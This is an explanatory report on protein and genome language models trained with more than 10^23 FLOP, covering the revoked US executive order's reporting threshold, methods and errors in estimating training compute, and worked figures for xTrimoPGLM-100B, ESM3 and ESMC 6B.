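# Protein and genome models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP

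## The 10^23 line and the models it was written for

Protein and genome models are AI systems that learn from the order of the amino acids in proteins or of the chemical letters in DNA. Biologists use them to predict a protein's shape or function, and to design proteins that no organism makes. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, set a reporting requirement for such models if they were trained with more than 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, but people who study biological AI still compare models against that threshold.

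### Molecules as strings of letters

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and nearly all proteins are built from the same twenty kinds, so a protein can be written as a string with one letter for each amino acid. The longer of the two chains in human insulin is FVNQHLCGSHLVEALYLVCGERGFFYTPKT. DNA needs only four letters, A, C, G and T, but its strings are much longer, with about three billion letters in the human genome. A cell builds a protein by reading a gene three letters at a time, and each triplet stands for one amino acid. Anyone who has sequenced an organism's DNA can therefore work out its proteins on a computer, which is how most entries in the protein databases were produced. In *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* (2024), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the main public databases held a little over 7 billion protein sequences, though the figure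 is rough because the databases overlap.

A language model learns from such strings by guessing letters. If the seventh letter of the insulin chain is hidden, the model gives each of the twenty amino acids a probability of being the missing one. An untrained model does no better than chance. The training program then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the true letter, C for cysteine, gets a slightly higher probability. After billions of such examples the model guesses well, because the letters follow biological patterns. This cysteine forms one of the bonds that hold insulin's two chains together, and the insulins of other animals have a cysteine in the same position. The model isn't taught about chemical bonds, but it learns which letters tend to occur together because of them. The hidden letter is itself the right answer, so nobody has to label the data and developers can train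 on whole databases.

ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, fills in missing pieces of a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, according to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026). A user can supply a fragment and a few keywords and get a whole protein back. Other models, including the Arc Institute's DNA model Evo 2, predict only the next letter, from left to right, the way a chatbot writes.

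Models that learn this way from proteins are called protein language models, and their counterparts for DNA and RNA are genome language models. Many of them use the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models, and Epoch AI noted that protein language models have improved a lot from being made bigger. Specialised models, such as the well-known AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, are a different family. According to Epoch AI, the largest protein language models take roughly ten times as much training compute as the largest specialised protein models, so a compute threshold covers mostly language models.

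### What the number counts

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts (the executive order calls them "model weights"). Most biological models have between tens of millions and a few billion of them. The training text is divided into tokens, and in these models a token is usually one amino acid or one DNA letter. The amount of arithmetic needed to process each token depends on the number of parameters, so doubling either the parameters or the tokens roughly doubles the total.

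Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. It is the total number of operations used to train a model, including those used to train any existing model that the developers built on. Chip makers quote a similar-looking figure, FLOP per second, which measures speed.

The executive order set thresholds for models in total operations and for computing clusters in operations per second. The cluster threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would perform 10^23 operations in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Real training runs reach perhaps 30 to 50% of peak speed, so half an hour to an hour is more realistic.

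Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* gives the example of an image model that took about 2,500 days of running time on a V100, a once-standard Nvidia chip, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At the same rate, 10^23 FLOP would take about 31,000 chip-days, or a thousand V100s running for a month. Few biology labs own that much hardware. Epoch AI's *Expanding Our Analysis of Biological AI Models* (February 2026) puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run in the high millions of dollars, so a run a tenth the size should cost under a million. That is a lot for a university group but very little for a large technology company.

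10^23 FLOP is a small amount of training compute for a chatbot. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, with the first protein model known to have crossed the line. Even the largest biological training runs are still about a hundred times smaller than those for frontier general AI models.

### What the order said

Under section 4.2(b) of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth of the general figure. Integer operations counted as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not avoid the duty by switching to integer arithmetic.

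Crossing the line did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. It meant telling the government about it. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information from industry, to collect three kinds of information from developers:

- what they were training or planning to train, and how they protected the process against attack;
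- who held the finished model's weights, and how they guarded them against theft;
- how the model had done in red-team tests, meaning deliberate attempts to find dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the results.

Until the government wrote guidance on such tests, companies were to report the results of any they had already run on certain risks. The first risk listed was that a model could make it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

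Later accounts tend to omit two details of the text. First, the two figures were temporary. The Secretary was supposed to define technical conditions and keep them up to date, and the figures applied only "until such technical conditions are defined". Second, the duty was aimed at "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined elsewhere as having "at least tens of billions of parameters". Few biological models are that big. The clause with the figures refers to "any model", which suggests that compute alone determined whether the duty applied, but a developer with a smaller model could have argued otherwise.

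The argument had little time to develop, because the executive order was revoked in January 2025. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required quarterly notifications for training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The proposal left biological models above 10^23 FLOP to "a separate survey".

### Why biology got a lower line

Section 4.2 does not explain the choice of 10^23, but Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written while the order was in force, gives a reason to treat biological models separately. Halstead points out that the usual worry about chatbots is that they could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, whereas some biological tools could advance the science itself and make possible a pathogen worse than any now known. If so, a model far too small to be a concern as a chatbot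 might still be one as a biological tool, and a threshold of 10^26 would miss it.

Halstead doubts, though, that compute is the right thing to measure. With chatbots, more compute fairly reliably means more capability, and so plausibly more risk. Biological tools vary more, and a small model trained on dangerous viruses could pose a greater risk than a huge one trained on everything. Halstead calls it an open question how well compute tracks risk for these tools. Epoch AI similarly thinks that progress in biological AI depends more on the supply and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for the capabilities relevant to misuse.

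The required testing could itself be dangerous. Red-teaming a chatbot mostly means checking whether it will repeat what experts already know, but testing whether a biological tool can design a deadlier virus could mean designing one and then making it to confirm the result. Halstead thinks governments should start by reviewing the published literature instead.

These objections seem strong enough that exceeding 10^23 FLOP should not count as a finding that a model is dangerous. The FLOP count measures how much computation went into training. It was useful to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can list a model's capabilities that early.

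### The number since January 2025

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The 10^23 line has had no legal force in the United States since then, though analysts still use it as a yardstick for large biological models. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a class of "covered frontier models", but federal agencies are to set that threshold through classified tests of cyber capability, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), thinks similar mechanisms could follow for biological and other weapons risks.

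The European Commission's guidelines to the EU AI Act also use the 10^23 figure. Under them, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, argues that the Commission could read "language" to include the language of proteins, which would bring in the largest version of ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues also want such models covered, but conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The European test, on its most natural reading, therefore leaves out the models that the American one singled out. From here on, "the 10^23 line" means the American figure.

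### Three questions, and who has tried to answer them

Even in 2024, when there were hardly any candidates, sources disagreed about which models the 10^23 line covered. Halstead listed three models that appeared to exceed the figure, including Galactica, a language model trained on scientific text and some biological data. Epoch AI thought Galactica probably fell outside the rule because most of its training data was not biological. The disagreement was over the word "primarily", so a more accurate estimate of training compute would not have settled it.

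Training compute figures can be unreliable. Developers often do not publish them, so outsiders have to estimate them. Published figures can also be attributed to the wrong model. For example, Qureshi and colleagues give a training compute of just over 10^24 FLOP for the smallest ESM3, the one anybody can download, but that figure belongs to the largest version, which has seventy times as many parameters.

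If training runs keep growing, a fixed threshold that only one or two exceptional models exceed in one year may be exceeded by routine work a few years later. That growth now looks less certain than it once did. Epoch AI's 2024 report described rapid growth in the compute used to train biological models. A year later, Villalobos and Atanasov, also at Epoch AI, examined a much larger set of models in *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage* and found a steep rise up to 2021, followed by a relative slowdown.

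Most of the independent estimates on this subject come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI systems and publishes research on where the technology is heading. The estimates often come with notes on the evidence and arithmetic behind them, so readers can check the calculations. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director says the organization aims to have decisions about AI based on the best available evidence. The Commerce Department cited its data in the proposed rule of 2024. Donors provide most of its funding. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and a separate funder, Sentinel Bio, paid for the work on biological models.

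The database is less complete than its size suggests. In June 2025 it held 368 biological models, only 147 of which had a compute estimate, and Epoch AI expected that some important models were missing. The 2026 expansion added 1,196 models released since September 2024, but researchers fully reviewed only 72 by hand and left most of the rest to AI tools. Again, only a small subset had compute figures. Epoch AI also knows little about what biotech and drug companies train in-house, and models they never describe publicly go uncounted.

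## How training compute is calculated, and how large the errors are

Developers rarely measure how many operations a training run takes, so the number has to be estimated, either from the model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The two estimates should agree, but they differ by a factor of about two for xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model that BioMap and Tsinghua University trained in 2023. This makes it a useful example of where the errors come from.

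### Counting the operations

A language model does most of its arithmetic by multiplying numbers by its parameters and adding up the results. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs about 2 × N operations to make a prediction. This computation is called the forward pass.

The training program then calculates how to change the parameters to improve the guess. It works backwards from the error, layer by layer. For each parameter, it calculates how the error would change with that parameter, in order to adjust the parameter, and how the error would change with the number that the parameter multiplied, in order to continue to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes about 4 × N operations per token, twice as many as the forward pass.

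That makes 6 × N operations per token. If the model processes D tokens during training, then

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 600 billion operations per amino acid, so the total reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 167 billion amino acids. A model with 1 billion parameters would need nearly 17 trillion.

The formula 6 × N × D is an approximation, and Epoch AI illustrates its error with the original transformer, a translation model from 2017. Adding up the operations in each layer gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The model had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, which is more than a third too high. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in tables that store the numbers representing each word. Looking up these numbers takes no arithmetic. A protein model has a vocabulary of about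 thirty symbols instead of thirty thousand words, so its tables are tiny and this error nearly disappears.

### When the rule gives the wrong answer

The easiest mistake is to use the number of unique tokens for D instead of the number of tokens processed. xTrimoPGLM-100B processed 1 trillion tokens, which gives the correct estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but many of those tokens were repeats because training went over the same proteins several times. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *xTrimoPGLM*, put the unique tokens at roughly 200 billion, while the first version of the paper (2023) put them at about 100 billion. Using the later figure for D would give 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, barely above the 10^23 threshold, and using the earlier one would give 6 × 10^22, which is below it.

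This mistake is easy to make with Epoch AI's database, because its dataset size column counts distinct datapoints and the number of passes over the data is in a separate column. In June 2025, that second column was filled in for only 105 of the 368 models. The published token figures for ESM3 can be misread in the same way.

*PROTMODERNBERT* (Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues, 2026) lists 137 billion tokens for both its own small protein model and an earlier one, AMPLIFY. Its own model did process 137 billion tokens in training, but AMPLIFY appears to have processed far more. The paper gives AMPLIFY's training compute as 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which implies about 2.2 trillion tokens for a model with 120 million parameters. The 137 billion is presumably the size of AMPLIFY's dataset, which would have been used about 16 times during training.

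D also includes letters that the model doesn't have to guess. In one set of experiments, Chen and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 letters and hid about 154 letters in each. The other 870 also went through the whole model and took as much compute per letter, so counting only the hidden letters would make the compute estimate almost seven times too low.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks of parameters. N therefore has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. Using the total number of parameters for ProGen3, a protein model with this design, would greatly overestimate its training compute.

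The formula 6 × N × D also omits the arithmetic a transformer does in attention when it compares each token with the others in the stretch of text it is reading, because these comparisons involve no parameters. In the forward pass, they take about 4 × length × width operations per token in each layer, where length is the number of tokens in the stretch and width is how many numbers represent each token. xTrimoPGLM-100B has 72 layers, a width of 10,240 and a maximum length of 2,048, so the comparisons add 3% to the formula's total. In a model with 150 million parameters, 30 layers and a width of 640, reading 1,024 letters at a time, they add about a quarter.

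Attention would double the training compute of xTrimoPGLM-100B only if the model processed about 68,000 amino acids at once, and most proteins have a few hundred. Genome models such as Evo 2 process much longer sequences, so the compute for their long contexts needs a separate calculation.

The rule works worst for structure predictors. BioMap's xT-Fold, which is built on xTrimoPGLM, feeds its predicted structure back into itself and predicts again, up to three more times. During training, the number of repeats varied randomly between 0 and 3, for an average of 1.5. If xT-Fold learns only from the final pass, as AlphaFold 2 does, each repeat adds 2 × N operations, and the 6 in the formula becomes about 9.

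Structure predictors also perform much of their computation on pairs of amino acids, so they may use a parameter hundreds of times for every amino acid in the protein. If D is the number of amino acids, the formula then gives far too low an estimate. Hardware records usually give a better estimate for these models.

### Working back from the chips

The hardware estimate needs no knowledge of the model at all:

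training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Papers often report the number of chips and the running time, and the manufacturer publishes the chip's peak speed. That speed depends on the number format, which papers do not always report, because a chip handles 16-bit numbers much faster than more precise 32-bit ones. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, which its developers trained for a week on a single V100 chip. They did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's special circuits for matrix arithmetic, and these details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

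Utilisation is harder to find. Large training runs typically reach only 30 to 50% of peak speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. When developers do not report utilisation, Epoch AI uses a figure from comparable models of the same period. This seems to be nearly always necessary for biological models. In June 2025, none of the 368 entries in the database included utilisation, only 80 included training time, and 149 included the number of chips.

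This is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever it can. Parameters and tokens are facts about the run that a paper can simply state, whereas the hardware method usually needs a guess. (If neither method is possible, Epoch AI can fall back on the cost of a run or on the model's benchmark scores, which are rougher still.)

Epoch AI sometimes combines the results of both methods, as it did for DNABERT, an early genome language model. DNABERT's developers trained it for about 25 days on eight 2080 Ti graphics cards. At a peak speed of 2.7 × 10^13 operations per second per card and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that gives 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The developers also reported 120,000 training steps, each with 2,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. With the model's 110 million parameters, that gives 8.1 × 10^19 FLOP. Epoch AI takes the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their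 product), which is 1.07 × 10^20 FLOP.

An ordinary average would have given almost the same result here, but the geometric mean is better when estimates are far apart, because errors in training compute are mostly proportional. For estimates of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the geometric mean is 10^23, ten times the lower estimate and a tenth of the higher one. The ordinary average is about 5 × 10^23, which is about 50 times the lower estimate and half the higher one.

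The documentation for the DNABERT entry gives the model's size as 16 million parameters in one place but uses 110 million in the compute calculation. With the smaller number, the compute estimate would be about seven times lower.

Epoch AI does not adjust its totals for precision. It counts a 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, although an A100, the Nvidia chip that BioMap used, can do sixteen times as many 16-bit operations per second as ordinary 32-bit ones. As developers move to formats with fewer bits, they can therefore reach 10^23 operations in less time and for less money. The executive order made no adjustment for precision either. Some sources count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single operation, so Epoch AI doubles their figures.

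### xTrimoPGLM-100B, calculated both ways

Training compute is 6 × 100 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens = 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the 10^23 threshold. Epoch AI published the same figure in 2024.

For the hardware estimate, Chen and colleagues supply the details. BioMap used 96 servers with eight A100 chips each, or 768 chips, from 18 January to 30 June 2023. That is 163 days, or about 14 million seconds. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 × 10^12 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the format that BioMap used. The calculation then goes as follows:

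| Assumed utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 100% (never happens) | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 30% | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 18% | 6 × 10^23 |

At the usual utilisation, the hardware estimate is about two to three times the operation count. To estimate compute for another protein model, ProtGPT2, Chen and colleagues assumed that an A100 performs 120 × 10^12 operations per second, 38% of its peak. At that speed, BioMap's cluster would have performed 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what they report for their own model. The count can be right only if the chips averaged about 18% of their peak speed over the five months.

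A similar project suggests that 18% is believable. BioMap borrowed its training framework from GLM-130B, a Chinese and English language model with 130 billion parameters. That model's developers had a cluster of the same size with the same chips for 60 days, and *GLM-130B* (2022) reports that they trained it on 400 billion tokens in that time. The training took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and the cluster's theoretical maximum was 1.24 × 10^24, so the chips averaged 25% of their maximum. The usual range of 30 to 50% was therefore too high for this set-up as well.

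Part of the low figure comes from BioMap's training settings, which saved memory by having the chips discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needed them. This adds roughly 2 × N operations per token, so the chips would have done about 8 × 10^23 operations in total, at 24% of their peak speed. Neither 6 × N × D nor Epoch AI's preferred measure of utilisation includes this repeated work, because that work depends on how the engineers ran the job and adds nothing to what the model learns.

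Idle time and failed attempts probably explain much of the rest. At the pace of GLM-130B, xTrimoPGLM-100B would have needed about 115 days, which leaves nearly seven weeks unexplained. According to *xTrimoPGLM* (2023), the run failed many times because of hardware faults. Training also collapsed when the developers switched the model from guessing hidden letters to a mix of tasks that included generating sequences, and they tried several ways of switching before one worked. Any such attempts between January and June used chip time without adding to the trillion tokens, but the number of days lost is unknown.

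Training may have continued after June 2023. *xTrimoPGLM*, which appeared that July, states that the model was still training in order to process as many tokens as possible. This can't explain the gap, because the trillion tokens and the chip time both cover the period up to 30 June, but it could mean that the finished model took more than 6 × 10^23 FLOP. However, the 2024 version and the *Nature Methods* version, *xTrimoPGLM* (2025), both still give 1 trillion tokens. The training settings also imply a planned total of 1 trillion, because the warm-up covered the first 3% of the samples and came to 30 billion tokens. If BioMap did train for longer, it has not reported the later tokens.

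The count of 6 × 10^23 FLOP therefore looks more trustworthy than the hardware estimate. Both are well above 10^23, so the choice of method doesn't affect whether this model is included. It would affect a model one tenth the size, trained on the same data with the same poor utilisation. The count would then be 6 × 10^22, below the threshold, while the usual hardware assumptions would give 1.0 to 1.7 × 10^23.

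### What the confidence grades mean

Epoch AI grades its training compute estimates as Confident, Likely or Speculative, depending on how far off they might be. Each grade stands for a range that should contain the true value with 90% confidence. The table applies these ranges to an estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, such as the one for xTrimoPGLM-100B, and to an estimate of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the 10^23 threshold.

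| Grade | Within a factor of | Range for 6 × 10^23 | Range for 9 × 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 2 × 10^23 to 1.8 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^22 to 2.7 × 10^23 |
| Likely | 10 | 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^21 to 9 × 10^23 |
| Speculative | 31 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^21 to 2.8 × 10^24 |

Of the six ranges, only the one for an estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP with a Confident grade lies entirely above 10^23. A model with that estimate and grade almost certainly exceeded 10^23 FLOP. With either of the weaker grades, the range for the same estimate extends below 10^23.

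Epoch AI doesn't say how likely the different values within a range are. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which seems a reasonable guess, a model with an estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP has a better than 99% chance of being above 10^23 if its grade is Confident, about 90% if it is Likely, and about 80% if it is Speculative. For an estimate of 9 × 10^22, the chance is between 44% and 48% whatever the grade, so evidence that only improves the grade hardly helps to place the model. A list that puts it below the threshold is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

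An estimate gets the top grade if the developers reported everything it needs. It can also get that grade if the only guess is about utilisation, which usually falls within a narrow range of 30 to 50%. xTrimoPGLM-100B gives some support to this rule. An outsider who knew only the hardware and assumed 40% utilisation would have estimated 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than twice the count but within a factor of three. More ambiguity lowers the grade to Likely, as the missing precision did for MedBERT. Speculative is for estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-4, for which it had to rely on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

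The ranges do not cover mistakes in the calculation. For example, counting only unique tokens for xTrimoPGLM-100B makes the result five or ten times too low, depending on the version of the paper used. Either error is larger than a Confident grade allows.

### Why a reported figure is often the same sum

Epoch AI labels a figure as "Reported" when the developers published it themselves. The developers usually calculated it the same way outside estimators do, rather than measuring it.

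Chen and colleagues report 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP for xTrimoPGLM-100B, close to Epoch AI's 6 × 10^23. They added up the matrix multiplications in the forward pass, multiplied by three to include the backward pass, and multiplied again by the number of training samples. This is 6 × N × D with attention included. The exact count of 101 billion parameters gives 6.06 × 10^23, and attention adds 3%, for a total of 6.2 × 10^23. Both figures use the same number of parameters and the same trillion tokens, so an error in the token count would change both by the same factor, and their agreement would not reveal it.

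Calculating training compute from token and parameter counts, rather than measuring it, lets developers compare models that ran on different chips. A measurement would include the work that BioMap's chips repeated to save memory, so the same model would appear to use more compute on a cluster with less memory. Developers can provide reliable inputs for the calculation because they know how many tokens the model processed and which parameters were active.

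Chen and colleagues' comparison table gives 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP for ESM2-15B, a protein model from Meta, and lists 15 billion parameters and 864 billion training tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, those inputs give 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about 50% more, and counting attention would raise the figure further.

For the smallest ESM2 model in that table, which has 150 million parameters, Martínez and colleagues estimated a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is 6 × N × D, or 9.2 × 10^20 FLOP. They call it a lower bound because the formula leaves out overheads such as parameter updates, data loading and communication between chips. The last two take time but hardly any arithmetic, so they affect utilisation and should not be included in a count of operations. For the upper bound, they scaled AMPLIFY's reported compute to the ESM2 model, which gave 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP. The bounds agree closely,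 but perhaps only because AMPLIFY's figure is itself a count of operations. Its listed batch size, sequence length and number of steps give about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula, against the reported 1.6 × 10^21.

ProtModernBERT is a rare case in which the developers published enough to check their reported training compute against both the hardware used and the model and dataset size. They trained it on 96 A100 chips for 20 hours and measured 48% of peak speed, which gives 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP. The estimate from its 140 million parameters and 137 billion training tokens is 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, almost nine times lower. The reported figure, 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP, matches neither. Including attention would raise the lower estimate by at most a quarter, which is too little to explain the difference, and the paper gives no other explanation.

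Under Epoch AI's rules, an estimate qualifies as Confident when all its details come directly from the developers, on the grounds that this leaves little room for error. The three figures for ProtModernBERT, which disagree by a factor of nine, suggest that the error can still be large. All three are below 10^23 FLOP by a factor of about 100 or more, so the disagreement doesn't affect whether the model passes that threshold. For a model such as ESM2-15B, a ninefold disagreement would be enough to put it on either side.

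## Protein models above the line

Three protein language models have published training compute figures clearly above 10^23 FLOP: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESMC 6B, and the largest version of ESM3. Their developers announced them between July 2023 and December 2024. xTrimoPGLM-100B and the largest ESM3 each have about 100 billion parameters. ESMC 6B has only about 6 billion, but it exceeded 10^23 FLOP because its developers trained it on far more tokens.

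### xTrimoPGLM-100B

BioMap and Tsinghua University described xTrimoPGLM-100B in a preprint in July 2023. By then they had trained it on 1 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Chen and colleagues wanted one model that could both analyse existing proteins and design new ones, so they trained it in two phases. In the first, which used 400 billion tokens, the model only predicted hidden amino acids, which made up about 15% of each sequence. In the second, which used 600 billion, it mostly generated missing stretches of protein one amino acid at a time. In trials with a 150-million-parameter version, a model that had already learned to predict hidden amino acids needed less than half as many further tokens to learn to generate as one trained from scratch.

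By the usual formula, the two training phases took 2.4 × 10^23 and 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so each exceeded the 10^23 threshold on its own. The running total passed 10^23 a sixth of the way through training. At an even pace, that would have been in mid-February 2023, though hardware failures may have delayed it. The executive order that set the threshold came months later, in October.

Training covered the model's 200 billion distinct amino acids roughly five times, but not evenly. UniRef90, a well-curated protein database, makes up only 53 billion of the 200 billion but supplied about 40% of the data processed in training. If that share refers to tokens, the model was trained on UniRef90 seven or eight times over and on the rest about four times. The rest is mostly metagenomic data, meaning sequences that researchers recover from soil, seawater or the human gut without first isolating the organisms.

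In the 2024 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues link to trained weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but don't say which model sizes are available there. The model is so big that fine-tuning it (training it a little further for a particular task) takes at least four A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, unless the user compresses it. BioMap ran its structure predictor, which contains the whole model, on a single A100 by storing each parameter in 4 bits.

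### ESM3 and its two token counts

EvolutionaryScale, whose team had already built several generations of ESM protein models, announced ESM3 in June 2024. In its *ESM3* announcement, the company said it had trained the largest version with over 10^24 FLOP, which it believed was the most compute ever used for a biological model. The supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025), published in *Science* in January 2025, reports 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for this version, which has 98.5 billion parameters.

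Anyone who tries to check that figure is likely to get the wrong answer at first. The token count in circulation is 771 billion, which Qureshi and colleagues, for example, quote from the 2024 version of the paper. With 98 billion parameters, that gives

6 × 98 billion × 771 billion ≈ 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP

which is less than half the reported figure. The explanation is that 771 billion is the number of unique tokens (the *Science* version has 768 billion). The supplement also lists the length of the run, 430,000 steps, and the number of tokens in each step, 4,194,304. Those are the numbers to use:

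430,000 × 4,194,304 ≈ 1.80 trillion tokens processed

6 × 98.5 billion × 1.80 trillion ≈ 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP

The match is exact to three figures, so the reported number is an operation count. Attention would add at most about 6%. A hardware estimate isn't possible because the supplement's infrastructure section describes the software and number formats but not how many chips EvolutionaryScale used or for how long.

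The mistake would lower ESM3's compute to 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still well above the line but would rank it behind xTrimoPGLM-100B. ESM3 in fact took nearly twice as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B, because the two models are almost the same size but ESM3 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens rather than 1 trillion.

Dividing 1.8 trillion by 768 billion suggests that the model went over its data 2.3 times, but this is also misleading. ESM3 learns from a protein's structure and known functions as well as its sequence, so a single amino acid can come with several tokens. The model adds these together before its main layers, which then process one combined token for each position in the protein. The 1.8 trillion counts positions. The 768 billion adds up the different kinds of token:

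| Kind of token | Unique tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 484 | 63% |
| Structure | 178 | 23% |
| Annotation (known functions) | 106 | 14% |

Some positions therefore count more than once. The annotation total, for instance, equals the number of amino acids from UniRef and MGnify, two databases the table already includes under sequence. Counting each position once leaves about 500 billion, so the model probably trained on its data three or four times. Even the unique counts are estimates. EvolutionaryScale picked training proteins at random from groups of similar ones, and Hayes and colleagues calculated how many different proteins this should have drawn.

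The executive order's test is whether a model was trained "primarily" on sequence data. The table shows that sequences make up 63% of ESM3's training tokens, so it meets the test on any ordinary reading of the word, although less obviously than a model trained only on sequences. EvolutionaryScale generated nearly a fifth of those sequence tokens (91 billion) with a small AI model that proposes new sequences to fit a known structure.

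That helper model had 200 million parameters, and the part of the system that turns structure tokens back into atomic coordinates had about 600 million. The figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP excludes both, though strictly they should be counted. Each is less than 1% of the size of the main model, so including them is unlikely to change the total much.

### The smaller versions of ESM3

EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 in three sizes, and trained the smallest size for two different lengths of time. Only the largest model crossed the line.

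| Parameters | Training steps | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 50,000 | 79 billion | 6.7 × 10^20 |
| 1.4 billion, longer run | 200,000 | 315 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 |
| 7.7 billion | 140,000 | 550 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| 98.5 billion | 430,000 | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 |

The model that anybody can download is a 1.4-billion-parameter version from the longer run. It took about 1/400 of the compute used for the largest model and falls below the line by a factor of 37. The weights of the bigger models are not available. Only the smallest size is public, according to *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study whose experiments required downloadable protein models. In January 2025 EvolutionaryScale opened Forge, a hosted service where users can run some of its models without having the weights. Biohub's *ESM3* page now also lists access through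 Amazon's cloud.

EvolutionaryScale also filtered the open model's training data to remove certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences. Hayes and colleagues tested how well the model's scores for mutated proteins correlated with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, filtering lowered the correlation from 0.28 to 0.17, about what a simple table of amino acid similarities achieves. For other proteins, the correlation hardly changed, going from 0.46 to 0.45. The precautions on the open model therefore concerned its data rather than its training compute, which was far too low for the order to cover.

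### ESMC 6B

EvolutionaryScale announced ESM Cambrian (ESMC) in December 2024. It is a separate family from ESM3 and takes only sequences as input. Its main purpose is to turn a protein into a list of numbers that other programs can use, for example to predict the protein's structure. Biohub's *ESMC* model card lists the training compute for all three sizes: 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP for the version with 300 million parameters, 2.17 × 10^22 for 600 million, and 2.37 × 10^23 for 6 billion.

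The largest one is 16 times smaller than xTrimoPGLM-100B and more than twice over the line. The EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* page shows how. EvolutionaryScale trained it for 1.5 million steps with about 4.2 million tokens in each, for a published total of 6.2 trillion tokens. With 6 billion parameters, this gives

6 × 6 billion × 6.2 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The small gap between this figure and the reported 2.37 × 10^23 comes from rounding. A transformer of the usual proportions has about 12 × width² parameters per layer. ESMC 6B has 80 layers and a width of 2,560, which gives 6.3 billion parameters. Multiplying the number of training steps by the tokens per step gives 6.3 trillion tokens. With these values, the formula gives 2.37 × 10^23. Working backward from the reported compute with a round 6 billion parameters would give 6.6 trillion tokens, slightly more than the model processed.

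The model's reported training compute is 2.4 times the 10^23 FLOP line. Epoch AI's best confidence grade allows for an error of a factor of three, which would put the lower bound at 8 × 10^22, but that range seems too wide for this model. The number of layers, width, batch size and number of steps are all public, and they multiply out to the reported total. The true operation count could be under 10^23 only if EvolutionaryScale had badly overstated one of them.

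Most of these 6 trillion tokens must be repeats, because protein databases do not contain that many amino acids in distinct sequences. The training data came from UniRef, MGnify and the Joint Genome Institute (JGI), a US government laboratory that sequences microbes and plants, and contained about 2.8 billion sequences (Biohub, 2026). ESM3's training data included about the same number of sequences from these three databases, totaling 416 billion amino acids. If ESMC used the same collection, it was trained on the full collection about 15 times.

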